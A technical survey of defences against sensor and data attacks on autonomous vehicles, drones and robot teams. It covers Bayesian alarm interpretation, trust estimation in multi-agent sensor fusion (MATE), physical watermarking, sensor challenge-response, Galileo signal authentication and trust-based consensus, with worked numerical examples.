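Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in computer networks. Axelsson imagines a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion but raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds would be correct. Axelsson expects people to soon ignore a detector that is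 usually wrong.

More evidence can overcome a low starting probability. A second, independent observation that is also 50 times as likely under an attack as under a fault would raise the probability of an attack from 4.8% to 71%. But successive readings are rarely independent, since a reflection that corrupts one GPS reading often corrupts the next.

In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) build this kind of updating into a controller. The software keeps a running probability that each sensor is under attack, starting each update from the last result. It also takes the previous alarm into account, so that repeated alarms aren't counted as independent evidence. When the probability is intermediate, the controller probes the sensor by choosing a safe command for which the predictions with and without that sensor differ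 most. The software stops using sensors that it classifies as compromised. In experiments with an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, this method did better than filters that only reduce the influence of outliers, especially during long attacks. But the model has no separate category for a broken sensor, so a lasting fault could look like an attack.

### When the attacker picks the moment

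The rate of 1 attack in 100,000 trips is an average, which can be misleading for a particular trip because attackers don't choose trips at random. Suppose they attack only trucks with valuable cargo, which account for 1 trip in 1,000. On those trips, the attack rate is 1 in 100, the same as the rate of benign anomalies, and the evidence that gave a 4.8% chance of attack at the average rate now gives a 98% chance. On all other trips, the chance is zero.

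A defender can assume a higher starting probability of attack when the cargo is valuable, but the attacker can respond by choosing different targets. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to succeed. The attacker therefore picks the third, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker anticipated it. A patient attacker can also wait until success is very likely, which makes past success rates a poor guide.

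Andersson and Dán's method has a similar weakness. They justify their choice of when the software should probe with a simplified model in which attacks start and stop with fixed probabilities, as a random fault might. They also treat attacks on different sensors as independent, arguing that a powerful attacker could target any of them. But such an attacker could also coordinate attacks on several sensors.

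The attacker also affects how strong the evidence from an alarm is. In the LandShark tests with a 10-reading window, an alarm was about 156 times as likely under the constant error as without an attack, and 56 times as likely under the random error. Under the greedy attack it was 0.75 times as likely, so an alarm was slight evidence against that attack. A defender therefore can't use a single figure, such as 50, for the strength of this evidence without knowing which attack to expect.

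Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that limits the worst expected loss across all plausible attack probabilities. In one of their examples, an attacker has two plans, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with 30%. A defender who expects the attacker to choose the better plan would spend the whole budget on blocking it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether that plan will work, there is a 40% chance they will switch to the other. Splitting the budget would then save an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for blocking only the better plan.

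## Estimating trust from whether sources agree

A defender who does not know which attack to expect can still compare sources and rely less on those whose data conflicts with the rest. *Trust* is a running estimate, usually between 0 and 1, of how much a system should rely on a source's data. A *trust-aware architecture* computes trust for each source and uses it to set how much that source influences perception, planning or control.

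In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) developed a detailed version of this approach for networks in which vehicles and other sensing platforms share observations. MATE stands for Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, and an *agent* is any member of the network that contributes data.

### The argument in four premises

The case for such a design rests on four premises:

1. Cryptography does not exclude insiders.
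2. Corrupted data eventually conflicts with physics or with honest sources.
3. The system can trace the conflict to the source that caused it.
4. Discounting that source restores the estimate.

The premise about insiders is the easiest to accept because an insider has valid credentials by definition. A sensor inside a single vehicle can also be an insider if someone tampered with it before the manufacturer installed it.

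Whether corrupted data must eventually conflict with something (premise 2) depends on how realistic the data is and whether honest agents can see the same area. If a false car jumps 10 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, it is moving at 100 m/s, and a check for physically plausible motion is enough to detect it. A false car that moves like a real one conflicts only with data from honest agents that can see the same patch of road. If there are none, there may never be a conflict. Even if a conflict does occur, it may come too late for a car that has one second to brake.

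Working out which source caused a conflict (premise 3) is harder than noticing the conflict. When one agent reports a pedestrian and another reports an empty road, either could be wrong. Discounting the inaccurate source (premise 4) helps only if the remaining sources still measure what the system needs to know.

### What the trust score measures

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, apply the idea to drones and define trust as the extent to which information "aligns with physical laws and accurately represents the true state of the environment". They distinguish *agent trust*, the degree to which an agent's information agrees with trusted agents and obeys physical laws, from *track trust*, the confidence that a tracked object exists and that its estimated state is consistent. Scores run from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete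 trust). An agent with a score in the middle is "untrusted", meaning that the evidence does not yet favour trust or distrust.

The general definition of trust refers to the true state of the environment, which no sensor measures directly. The definition of agent trust therefore uses agreement with already trusted agents instead. This works when the trusted agents are honest. If they are not, an honest agent that correctly contradicts them will lose trust.

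### Why not use Byzantine methods?

Byzantine methods already tolerate components that report false information. In their drone study, Hallyburton and Pajic argue that these methods are poorly suited to perception, because perception systems miss objects and detect ones that aren't there even without an attack. Buildings and vehicles block views, weather degrades images, and detectors make mistakes. Such natural errors are rare in ordinary fault-tolerant computing, so a component that disagrees with the consensus there is probably faulty.

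A rule that permanently excludes any drone that departs from the consensus would soon exclude honest drones. Suppose ten objects are in view and a good detector misses each one in 5% of frames, independently. An honest drone then reports all ten in only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of frames, and the rule would exclude it within ten frames with a probability of more than 99%.

Honest agents can disagree, which is a good reason not to exclude an agent at its first disagreement, but not every worst-case method does so. Marzullo's intervals allow each honest sensor some error, and the transient-fault models of Park and colleagues allow an honest sensor to be badly wrong for a short time. These methods need a limit on honest errors, and it is hard to set one for how long a parked bus may hide a pedestrian. Trust estimation does not need a strict limit because each disagreement lowers trust slightly,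 but it lacks the guarantee that the worst-case methods provide when their assumptions hold.

The standard check in object tracking does not provide such a guarantee either. Tracking software gives each possible object a *track score*, the logarithm of the odds that the object is real. A detection raises the score, and a miss by an agent that should have seen the object lowers it. *Bayesian Methods for Trust in Collaborative Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2024) shows that even a few compromised agents can defeat this score.

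The reason is that detections can count for far more than misses. If agents detect a real object 90% of the time, each miss changes the score by ln(1 − 0.9) = −2.3. The largest gain from one detection is

ln[P_D / ((2π)^(η/2) β √|R|)]

where P_D is the detection probability, η the number of dimensions measured, β the expected density of false alarms, and |R| the determinant of the noise covariance. For a position in two dimensions with 1 metre of noise in each, and one false alarm expected per million square metres, the gain is 11.9. Three honest agents that see nothing subtract only 6.9, so the score of a false object still rises by 5 per frame. It would take six honest agents to outweigh one liar. With Hallyburton and Pajic's own settings, one compromised agent facing three honest ones needs at least six frames to get a false object confirmed, which is 0.6 seconds at ten frames a second.

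The score fails because it treats a well-placed false alarm as extremely unlikely, which is true only if false alarms occur at random and not if an attacker chooses where to put them. It also doesn't track which agent reported what, so an agent that has already invented five objects gets the same weight when it invents a sixth.

### How the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator works

MATE keeps such a record for every agent and every tracked object. It stores each trust value as a *Beta distribution*, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Roughly, α counts the evidence in favour of trust and β the evidence against. The mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β makes the distribution narrower. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 0.5, but it takes much more new evidence to change the mean of the second.

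Each step begins with decay, which makes the old trust values less certain. In the 2024 version by Hallyburton and Pajic, the software slightly reduces the total α + β. For example, reducing Beta(20, 5) by a tenth gives Beta(18, 4.5). The mean is still 0.8, but new evidence counts for more. Without decay, an agent with a long good record would remain highly trusted well after someone had compromised it.

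**Field of view.** The software then predicts which objects each agent should be able to see, so that an agent does not lose trust for missing something it could not have seen. A drone's downward camera sees to each side by an angle of arctan(n/(2f)), where n is the image width and f the focal length, both in pixels. With n = 1,000 and f = 500, the angle is 45 degrees, so a drone at a height of 100 metres sees 100 metres to each side. Other objects can block the view of agents near the ground, so Hallyburton and Pajic estimate the visible area by tracing the paths of LiDAR rays.

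**Pseudomeasurements.** Trust can't be measured directly, so the software computes *trust pseudomeasurements* from the shared data. Each has a value v and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1. In the 2024 version, an object gets one pseudomeasurement from each agent that should see it. The value is 1 if the agent reports something there and 0 if it doesn't, and the confidence is the trust in that agent. An agent likewise gets one pseudomeasurement from each object it should see. The value is the trust in the object if the agent reported it, and one minus that trust if it didn't. The confidence depends on how certain the trust in the object is.

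**Alternating updates.** Trust in objects depends on trust in agents and vice versa, so the software first updates trust in the objects using the previous trust in the agents, then updates trust in the agents using the new trust in the objects. Hallyburton and Pajic took the idea from Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that handles several unknowns by updating one at a time while holding the others fixed.

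Suppose four agents, each with a trust of 0.5, should all see a certain spot, and only agent D reports a car there. Trust in the car starts at Beta(1, 1). D's report adds a measurement of 1 and the other agents add three measurements of 0, each with confidence 0.5, which gives Beta(1.5, 2.5), with a mean of 0.375. D then receives a measurement of 0.375 for reporting the car, and the others each receive 0.625 for not reporting it. D's next report will count for less, which further lowers trust in its false objects and, in turn, in D. If two agents had reported the car and two had not, the mean would have stayed at 0.5 and this feedback would not have started.

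**Updating the distribution.** The new parameters are

α ← α + Σ c v

β ← β + Σ ω c (1 − v)

where the sums run over the new measurements and ω is a weight, normally 1. Hallyburton and Pajic want trust to build slowly and fall quickly, so they allow ω to be larger when v is below a threshold.

Take an agent at Beta(2, 2) that receives measurements of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, each with confidence 0.8. With equal weights, the calculation is

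α = 2 + 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 3.52

β = 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 2.88

and the mean is 3.52/6.40 = 0.55. Two good measurements outweigh one bad one, and trust rises slightly from 0.5. If the bad measurement counts three times, β becomes 2 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 3 × 0.72 = 4.32 and the mean is 3.52/7.84 = 0.45. The same evidence now lowers trust.

The extra weight also makes honest mistakes more expensive. If these good and bad measurements keep arriving in fixed proportions, trust settles at a level that depends on the share of bad ones:

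| Share of bad measurements | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, bad ones weighted threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.48 |

An honest drone could easily produce bad measurements a quarter of the time if its view is often blocked in ways the software fails to predict. With the threefold weight, it would then have less trust than a newcomer. This is a milder form of the problem that Hallyburton and Pajic see in Byzantine methods, and its severity depends on ω.

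**Trust-weighted fusion.** Finally, the software uses trust to decide how much each agent affects the estimate. MATE does this through the Kalman gain. In its simplest form, the idea is to multiply the gain by the source's mean trust τ:

x̂ = x̄ + τ K r

When the LandShark's left encoder slipped and gave 1.80 m/s, its residual was 0.80 m/s and its gain was 0.308, so without trust weighting it would have raised the speed estimate by 0.25 m/s. A trust of 0.45 reduces that increase to 0.11 m/s, and a trust of 0.1 reduces it to 0.025 m/s.

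The drones use a trust-weighted form of covariance intersection, in which each agent's weight is its mean trust divided by the total for all agents. If two agents with a trust of 0.9 place a car at 10.0 and 10.2 metres and one with a trust of 0.1 places it at 15 metres, all with equal uncertainty, the result is 10.4 metres. An unweighted average would give 11.7 metres. A false report still influences the weighted average, and its influence grows with the size of the error, whereas a median would limit it. A report with a very large error would normally fail the matching step and start a separate track, which the software would have to recognize as false.

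Trust weighting cannot replace missing information. The vehicle in the earlier drift example had only one source of position, and an attacker could move the estimate at 1 m/s without triggering an alarm. If everything else stayed the same, a trust of 0.45 would slow the drift to 0.45 m/s, or 27 metres a minute.

### What the mathematics leaves out

The updates are fast because each trust value has its own small formula. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that this treats the values as independent when they are not, since the software computes each agent's trust by comparing that agent with the others. The 2024 paper also treats successive measurements as independent, although tracking errors tend to carry over from one measurement to the next.

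This can make the estimator overconfident. Suppose the software wrongly predicts for one second that an agent can see a pedestrian who is behind a van. At ten frames a second, the agent receives ten bad measurements for one error. If each has a value of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.8, trust falls from 0.5, the mean of Beta(2, 2), to 0.23, even with equal weights and no attack.

There is also no proof that the alternating updates converge to the right answer, or to any answer. Hallyburton and Pajic report that the updates converge quickly in practice, but this is little evidence that the answer is right, because they would also converge quickly in a network where the members of a compromised majority agreed with each other.

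### Four agents at an intersection

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in a simulated intersection with four agents and three case studies. The best-known result, a 94% cut in the tracking error caused by the attack, comes from one of them:

| Case study | Effect of trust-weighted fusion on attack-driven tracking error |
|---|---|
| Case 0 | 94% lower |
| Case 1, two of four agents compromised | 76% lower |
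| Case 2 | No significant change in total error |

The middle result is surprising, because with two of four agents compromised, no method can guarantee recovery from the readings alone. But the theorem only implies that some attack will succeed, and a simulation tests particular attacks. If the two compromised agents invent different objects in a shared field of view, one agent reports each false object and three contradict it. If they invent the same object, the vote is tied at two each. The 76% is therefore evidence about the simulated attack, and does not show that the method can tolerate any attack on half the network.

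The paper's accuracy of nearly 90% measures how close the estimated trust was to its target, which is 1 for an honest agent and 0 for a compromised one. It is not the share of compromised agents that the method caught. The scores were 87% for agents and 92% for tracked objects. Hallyburton and Pajic's drone study defines this kind of score as one minus the error, where the error is 1 − τ for an honest agent and τ for a compromised one, and τ is the mean trust.

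The average on this measure can be high even when the compromised agent goes undetected. Suppose three honest agents have a trust of 1 and a compromised agent has a trust of 0.52. The accuracies are 1, 1, 1 and 0.48, which average 87%, yet a threshold of 0.5 would classify the compromised agent as trustworthy. If the honest agents each had a trust of 0.87 and the compromised one had 0.13, the average would again be 87%, but the same threshold would classify every agent correctly.

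A defence that runs all the time must also do little harm when nobody is attacking. Hallyburton (2025), in the dissertation *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy*, reports that the method kept its high performance in simulations without an attack. The dissertation also reports that the method weakened attacks that add false objects, hide real ones, or move them to the wrong place.

### Fifty simulated drones

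The drone study replaces the central computer with a network in which every drone estimates trust for itself, using data from its neighbours. Hallyburton and Pajic placed 50 drones with downward cameras over a simulated town. The drones share lists of tracked objects, not images, which keeps each drone's transmissions below 35 kilobits a second. Uncompressed full-HD video would need nearly 500 megabits a second. Without the images, a neighbour can check whether a report is consistent but cannot see the image it came from.

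The main case study used 25 of the drones. After 1.5 seconds without an attack, some of them began reporting false objects. *Precision*, the share of reported objects that are real, fell at first both with and without trust estimation. With trust estimation, it returned to its pre-attack level within a few seconds. Trust accuracy also dropped when the attack began, then recovered to nearly 80%.

The temporary drop matters more for a car than for a surveillance drone. The estimator discounts an agent only after several frames of conflict, and until then the false objects remain in the shared picture. A drone that is mapping traffic can correct its map afterwards, but by then a car may already have braked hard for a false pedestrian.

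Hallyburton and Pajic varied the number of drones from 10 to 50, and trust accuracy improved consistently as the number increased, both with and without an attack. In one layout of ten drones, a drone whose view overlapped with four others could build up considerable confidence about trust. Another drone's view overlapped with no other drone's, so nothing could confirm or contradict its reports. Even the full network could not reach perfect accuracy, because some objects were visible to only one drone.

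They also varied the share of compromised drones from 10% to 80%, well past the half limit, but present the results only in charts. They warn that inaccurate *priors*, the trust values that agents start with, can badly harm detection, but do not measure how much harm a given inaccuracy does. The drones, attacks and sensor errors were all simulated, and the drones flew fixed routes regardless of what they detected. The study therefore shows how the shared picture changes, but not what a drone acting on that picture would do.

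### One vehicle with a compromised sensor

A single car can apply the same reasoning to its own sensors. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who has compromised one sensor from the inside, for example through malicious hardware added in the supply chain. The attacker can change that sensor's data before it reaches the car's computer, but cannot see the other sensors or the driving software.

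Compromising only the camera had little effect on safety, because the fusion software relied on LiDAR for distance. Attacks on the LiDAR were much more serious. In simulated drives with Apollo, false LiDAR data made one car brake hard for an object that was not there and another hit a stopped car, even though both also used a camera.

The first of the paper's two defences, a *data-asymmetry monitor*, keeps a separate track score for each sensor in addition to the combined one. The software accepts an object only if the combined score is high enough and the two separate scores are close:

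L_combined ≥ τ_c and |L_LiDAR − L_camera| < τ_v

where τ_c and τ_v are thresholds. Suppose a false object adds 3 to the LiDAR score in every frame, while each miss by the camera subtracts 2.3. The combined score rises by 0.7 per frame and passes a threshold of 5 after eight frames. The difference grows by 5.3 per frame and passes a threshold of 20 after four, so the monitor flags the object before the tracker would have confirmed it.

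The monitor can miss attacks that change only an object's distance, because a single image does not measure distance. If an attacker moves an object's LiDAR points straight towards the car, they still line up with the object in the image, and the two sensors appear to agree. The second defence therefore uses a neural network to estimate distance from the image, then tracks objects separately for each sensor and compares the tracks. The estimate is rough, but the software can check the LiDAR distance against it.

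Hallyburton and colleagues tested the defences on recorded drives from two public collections, with 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which an attack on the LiDAR data made the car perceive more danger than it had without the attack, with KITTI first and nuScenes second:

| Attack on LiDAR data | Ordinary fusion | With the monitor | With separate tracks |
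|---|---|---|---|
| Add a false object | 56 / 36 | 25 / 22 | 3 / 2 |
| Replay old data forwards | 44 / 31 | 28 / 17 | 8 / 2 |
| Replay old data in reverse | 44 / 23 | 17 / 14 | 14 / 2 |
| Remove an object | 5 / 14 | 5 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Move an object along the line of sight | 60 / 57 | 35 / 41 | 0 / 1 |

Separate tracks did much better than the monitor, especially against the attack that moves objects along the line of sight. The paper's introduction gives slightly more favourable figures than these, with false-object attacks succeeding less than 20% of the time under the monitor and unsafe incidents below 5% for every attack with separate tracks.

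The test counted only cases in which the car saw danger where there was none, so the low figures for removing an object do not mean that the attack is harmless. Hallyburton and colleagues state that the test did not cover cases in which the road looks safe but isn't.

On KITTI, both defences, the monitor and separate tracks, made removing objects from the LiDAR data about seven times as effective an attack. With ordinary fusion, the attack caused an extra 0.06 missed objects per frame, because the camera still detected most of the removed objects. The figure was 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with separate tracks.

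This happens because neither defence can tell a false object added to one sensor's data from a real object erased from the other's. In either case only one sensor detects the object, and both defences assume it is false. The system has found a conflict (premise 2) but cannot trace it to a source (premise 3), so it follows a fixed rule, which is wrong whenever the attack has erased a real object. For a car, this may well be the more dangerous error, because a needless stop is usually safer than driving into an object that the camera had detected.

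### Do good priors relax the half limit?

When two sources disagree, a prior on each one's trustworthiness can settle which to believe. In their drone study, Hallyburton and Pajic claim that using priors gives their method an advantage over those that require a majority of agents to be secure. Drones known to be well protected can start with high trust and outweigh uncertain ones, while new drones start with neutral trust and little influence.

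Hallyburton and Pajic's 2024 paper has the clearest test, a simulation of three agents with partly overlapping views. In one case, agents 0 and 2 each reported a false object. All three agents could see the location of agent 2's false object, so the estimator correctly distrusted agent 2. Only agents 0 and 1 could see the location of agent 0's false object, and the estimator could not determine which of them was right. When Hallyburton and Pajic gave agent 1, which was honest, a prior with a mean of 0.8 and the strength of ten observations, the estimator correctly distrusted agent 0 and its false object. In another case, agent 2 invented both false objects, and the other two agents' reports exposed it without any prior.

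The test did not include a wrong prior. Agents 0 and 1 were in symmetrical positions, since agent 0 reported an object and agent 1 denied it. If the prior had favoured agent 0, the same calculation would have confirmed the false object and assigned low trust to the honest agent.

Bayes' rule shows what a prior can achieve. Suppose three drones report a car and two report an empty road. The three are ordinary drones, each with a 20% chance of being compromised, and the two are well protected, each with a 1% chance. Assume that the chances are independent and that the reports fit either explanation equally well. The probabilities of the two explanations are then in the ratio

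(0.2³ × 0.99²) : (0.01² × 0.8³) ≈ 153 : 1

in favour of the empty road. Two drones have outvoted three, and the system has tolerated a compromised majority. This does not contradict the half limit, because the priors are information beyond the readings.

MATE's own rule may make less use of the same information. In the 2024 version, an agent's trust sets the weight of its vote. The three ordinary drones, each with a trust of 0.8, have a combined weight of 2.4, while the two protected drones, each with a trust of 0.99, have 1.98, so the weighted vote favours the false car. The protected drones would then lose trust for denying it. The prior also fades as new measurements arrive, and if most of those come from compromised agents, they will move trust in the wrong direction.

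Even ideal use of the priors only moves the limit. An attacker who compromises the two protected drones can now make the system reject a real car that three honest drones report, again with odds of 153 to 1. Without the priors, the attacker would have needed three drones. The 1% figure therefore has to be right for the attacker the network actually faces. If the protected drones were really as vulnerable as the others, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of the car.

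Independence between sources matters just as much. The drone study considers an attacker who compromises several drones from the same manufacturer. If the two protected drones share a design, one flaw could expose both, and the chance of losing both to an attack would be close to 1% instead of 1 in 10,000. The odds that the road is empty would then fall from 153:1 to about 1.5:1.

Priors therefore let a system survive a compromised majority if they are correct about which agents an attacker can reach. Comparing the agents' reports cannot show whether the priors are correct, because the reports in this example fit both explanations equally well.

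## Evidence of trust that the attacker does not control

If most sources report the same false information, comparing their reports will favour it. A defender then needs evidence other than the reports to judge which sources to trust. For example, the defender can secretly disturb the machine and look for the response, check a cryptographic tag, or measure the direction a radio message came from. Such evidence can show that a minority of sources is correct, but only if the attacker cannot fake it as easily as the reports.

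### A secret signal in the commands

To see why the usual residual test misses a replay attack, suppose the controller computes its commands as u = L x̂, where L is a fixed matrix. Let d be the gap between the filter's present prediction and its prediction at the same point in the recording. During the replay, the gap follows

d(k+1) = (A + BL)(I − KC) d(k)

In many systems this gap shrinks to zero. The filter's estimates then match those from the recorded run, and its residuals look as normal as they did during the recording.

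Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy called *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small random signal Δu to each command and keeps it secret. The real machine responds to the present signal, but the recording contains the response to an old one. The gap becomes

d(k+1) = (A + BL)(I − KC) d(k) + B(Δu(k) − Δu_old(k))

and no longer dies away, because the two random signals keep differing. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, compare the watermark to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends another to check that the reply is fresh.

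Take a LandShark encoder, whose residual has a variance of 0.02 when healthy. Suppose the watermark changes the speed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and that each change affects only the next reading. Under replay, the missing new response adds 0.01 to the residual's variance and the old response adds another 0.01, so the variance doubles to 0.04. A test that adds up 50 squared residuals takes five seconds. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, its chance of catching the replay depends heavily on the size of the watermark:

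| Watermark (standard deviation, m/s) | Variance added to the robot's speed | Chance of detecting the replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | more than 99.9% |

The watermark makes the robot's speed jitter even when no one is attacking. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) measures the resulting loss of performance with the standard LQG cost, a weighted sum of the average squared deviation from the target and the average squared command. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a system of four water tanks with watermarks that raised this cost by 10% to 100%. In one example, a watermark that raised it by 30% allowed a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect a replay. An operator would have to accept that 30% increase every day to protect against an attack that may never come. A drone with a small battery or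 a car with passengers may not be able to tolerate much jitter.

A watermark can also help tell an attack from a fault. The software generates the watermark, so it can check whether the sensor readings correlate with it. Readings from a badly calibrated encoder still correlate with the watermark, while a replayed recording does not. The check can't separate every fault from an attack, because a stuck sensor's readings don't correlate with the watermark either.

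Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a watermark cannot expose every attack. For example, an attacker could track a drone by radar and send it false satellite signals that place it 20 metres east of its true position. The false position still moves whenever the drone does, so it still shows the expected response to the watermark. An attacker who can read the commands can also calculate the response the sensors should show.

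For some of these cases, Weerakkody and colleagues propose a variant of the secretly changing system described earlier. They leave the machine unchanged and attach extra components, with their own sensors, that respond to the machine's state in a secret, changing way. Unlike the earlier version, this one is designed to counter an attacker who can read and alter every channel. In simulation, an attacker who knew the secret sequence of changes altered the water levels without being detected, but one who knew only the sequence's statistics was easy to detect. The variant requires more hardware and seems no better suited than the earlier version to verifying a car's position.

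### Silencing a sensor at random

Active sensors such as LiDAR and radar send out a signal and measure what comes back, so they allow a simpler challenge in which the sensor skips a transmission at a random moment. If a signal still arrives, someone else sent it. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) develops this idea under the name PyCRA. Its case studies include detecting attacks on magnetic encoders, which measure a wheel's rotation through a magnetic field, and keeping the encoders usable during an attack. The paper reports accurate and reliable detection.

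Suppose a LiDAR skips one pulse in 100, and an attacker who cannot see which ones has to fake the returns of 200 pulses per scan. The attacker's chance of avoiding every skipped pulse is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, in one scan and about 0.2% over three. The sensor loses only 1% of its measurements, and skipping pulses doesn't disturb the vehicle's motion as a watermark does.

The method depends on the attacker's reaction time. If the attacker's equipment fires only when it detects a real pulse, it stays quiet during the skipped ones and the attack goes undetected. An attacker who needs time to notice the silence will keep transmitting into it, but the sensor can detect this only if it samples fast enough. The method also fails against an object designed to fool LiDAR, because the object emits no signal of its own. It can't be used with cameras or GNSS receivers, which have no transmission to skip.

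### Authenticated satellite signals

A satellite can prove its identity to a GNSS receiver even though the receiver cannot challenge it. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, does this through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each participating satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data with short cryptographic tags, and the system releases the key for checking each tag only later. Receivers reject any message that arrives after its key became public, so a forger cannot use a released key to fake a message they will accept.

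Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, has been operational since 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* (2025) by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo. A year later, the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reported that manufacturers around the world were building it into commercial receivers. EUSPA also plans for Galileo to broadcast authentication data for GPS messages (EUSPA, 2026).

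OSNMA protects what the message contains but not when it arrives, and a receiver calculates its position from arrival times. An attacker can therefore capture genuine signals and rebroadcast them, which ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) calls *meaconing*. Suppose the attacker's antenna is at position p, satellite i is at sᵢ, and the rebroadcast takes an extra time τ to reach the victim. The victim's receiver measures the distance

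ρᵢ = ‖p − sᵢ‖ + cτ

for every satellite, where c is the speed of light. It then looks for a position and a clock error that explain these distances. The position p and the clock error τ explain them all exactly. The receiver therefore reports the location of the attacker's antenna, every tag is valid, and RAIM finds no disagreement between the satellites.

The delay leaves one clue, an apparent jump in the receiver's clock of 10 microseconds if the signals travel an extra 3 kilometres. A receiver with a good clock can detect this. But if a cheap clock's rate is uncertain by one part in a million, ten seconds without a signal are enough to hide the jump, and an attacker can create that gap by jamming.

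Galileo's next step is the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), which also protects distance measurements. Satellites encrypt part of the ranging signal. A receiver records some of the encrypted signal and checks it against published code sequences, which it can decrypt only with a key that OSNMA releases later. Users therefore don't have to store secret keys, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours on 16 September 2026, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) calls this the first civil position authenticated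 through both the data and the distances.

An attacker cannot generate the encrypted signal in advance, which rules out ordinary forgery. But a complete copy of the genuine signal contains the code, so a rebroadcast can still pass unless the receiver detects the delay. The planned service also authenticates only once every 30 seconds, with a further delay of up to a few seconds. A car on a motorway travels 900 metres in 30 seconds, so it needs another defence between authentications.

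Authentication doesn't keep the signal available either. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming can overcome and degrade OSNMA. The receiver must then either go without a satellite position or accept unauthenticated signals, which lets an attacker easily bypass the cryptography.

### Trust from the direction of a radio signal

Robots in a team usually share data by radio, and the radio signal carries evidence that the sender didn't write into the message. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) builds on a method that Stephanie Gil, one of the paper's authors, developed with other colleagues. A robot measures how strongly each message arrives from every direction. Reflections from walls and objects make this profile characteristic of the transmitter's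 location, so messages from the same transmitter have very similar profiles.

This exposes a *Sybil attack*, in which one attacker pretends to be many members of a network. A robot that invents ten teammates can give each a different name and report, but all ten messages come from one antenna. The receiving robot turns the comparison into a number α for each message, close to 1 if the sender appears to be a distinct robot and close to 0 if it appears to be invented.

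The measurement can show that a sender physically exists as a separate robot, but not that its data is true. A compromised robot with its own body and radio would look like any other, and so would an honest robot whose GPS receiver someone is spoofing. The method is therefore strong against a majority made up of fake robots, but does nothing against a majority of real, compromised robots unless some other physical evidence reveals them.

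### Agreement with a dishonest majority

Yemini and colleagues prove what a team of robots could achieve with such evidence, whatever its source. The robots must reach *consensus*, or agree on one number, such as a common heading. Each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. Without trust observations, honest robots are guaranteed to agree only if the number of malicious robots is less than half the network's connectivity, which is roughly the number of separate routes between any two robots.

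In the new method, robot i receives a trust observation α_ij(k) between 0 and 1 with each message from neighbour j, and keeps a running total:

β_ij(t) = Σ (α_ij(k) − 1/2)

It includes neighbour j in its average only while this total is zero or more. The robots can also spend some time collecting observations before they begin to average. The theorem has these conditions:

- The honest robots form a connected network among themselves, so that a message can pass between any two of them without going through a malicious robot.
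- Observations of honest neighbours average more than 1/2, and observations of malicious neighbours average less than 1/2. For simplicity, the proof gives all honest neighbours the same average and all malicious neighbours the same average.
- The observations are independent across time and between pairs of robots, and each pair's observations keep the same distribution.
- All values stay within a known range, so that a robot that reports an absurd number gives itself away.

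Under these conditions, the honest robots agree on a value with probability 1, however many malicious robots there are. From some finite time onward, every honest robot also classifies all its neighbours correctly.

The time this takes depends on the margin E, the distance between the average observation and 1/2. After t observations, the probability that a robot misjudges a particular neighbour is at most

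exp(−2tE²)

With E = 0.1, this bound falls to 1% when 0.02t = ln 100, or after about 230 observations. At ten messages a second, that takes 23 seconds. The guarantee covers one pair at one moment. A stricter bound covers the chance that any honest robot misjudges any neighbour at any later time. The table applies both to a team of 15 honest and 30 malicious robots:

| Margin E | Observations for one pair, 1% error | Observations for all pairs and all later times, 1% error |
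|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 920 | about 3,280 |
| 0.1 | about 230 | about 750 |
| 0.2 | about 58 | about 170 |

These figures are pessimistic because the bound allows observations to scatter over the whole range from 0 to 1. Yemini and colleagues simulated a team of this size with a margin of only 0.05 and much less scatter. At the middle of their three noise levels, the normal approximation gives about 29 observations to reduce the error for one pair to 1%, while the bound gives 920.

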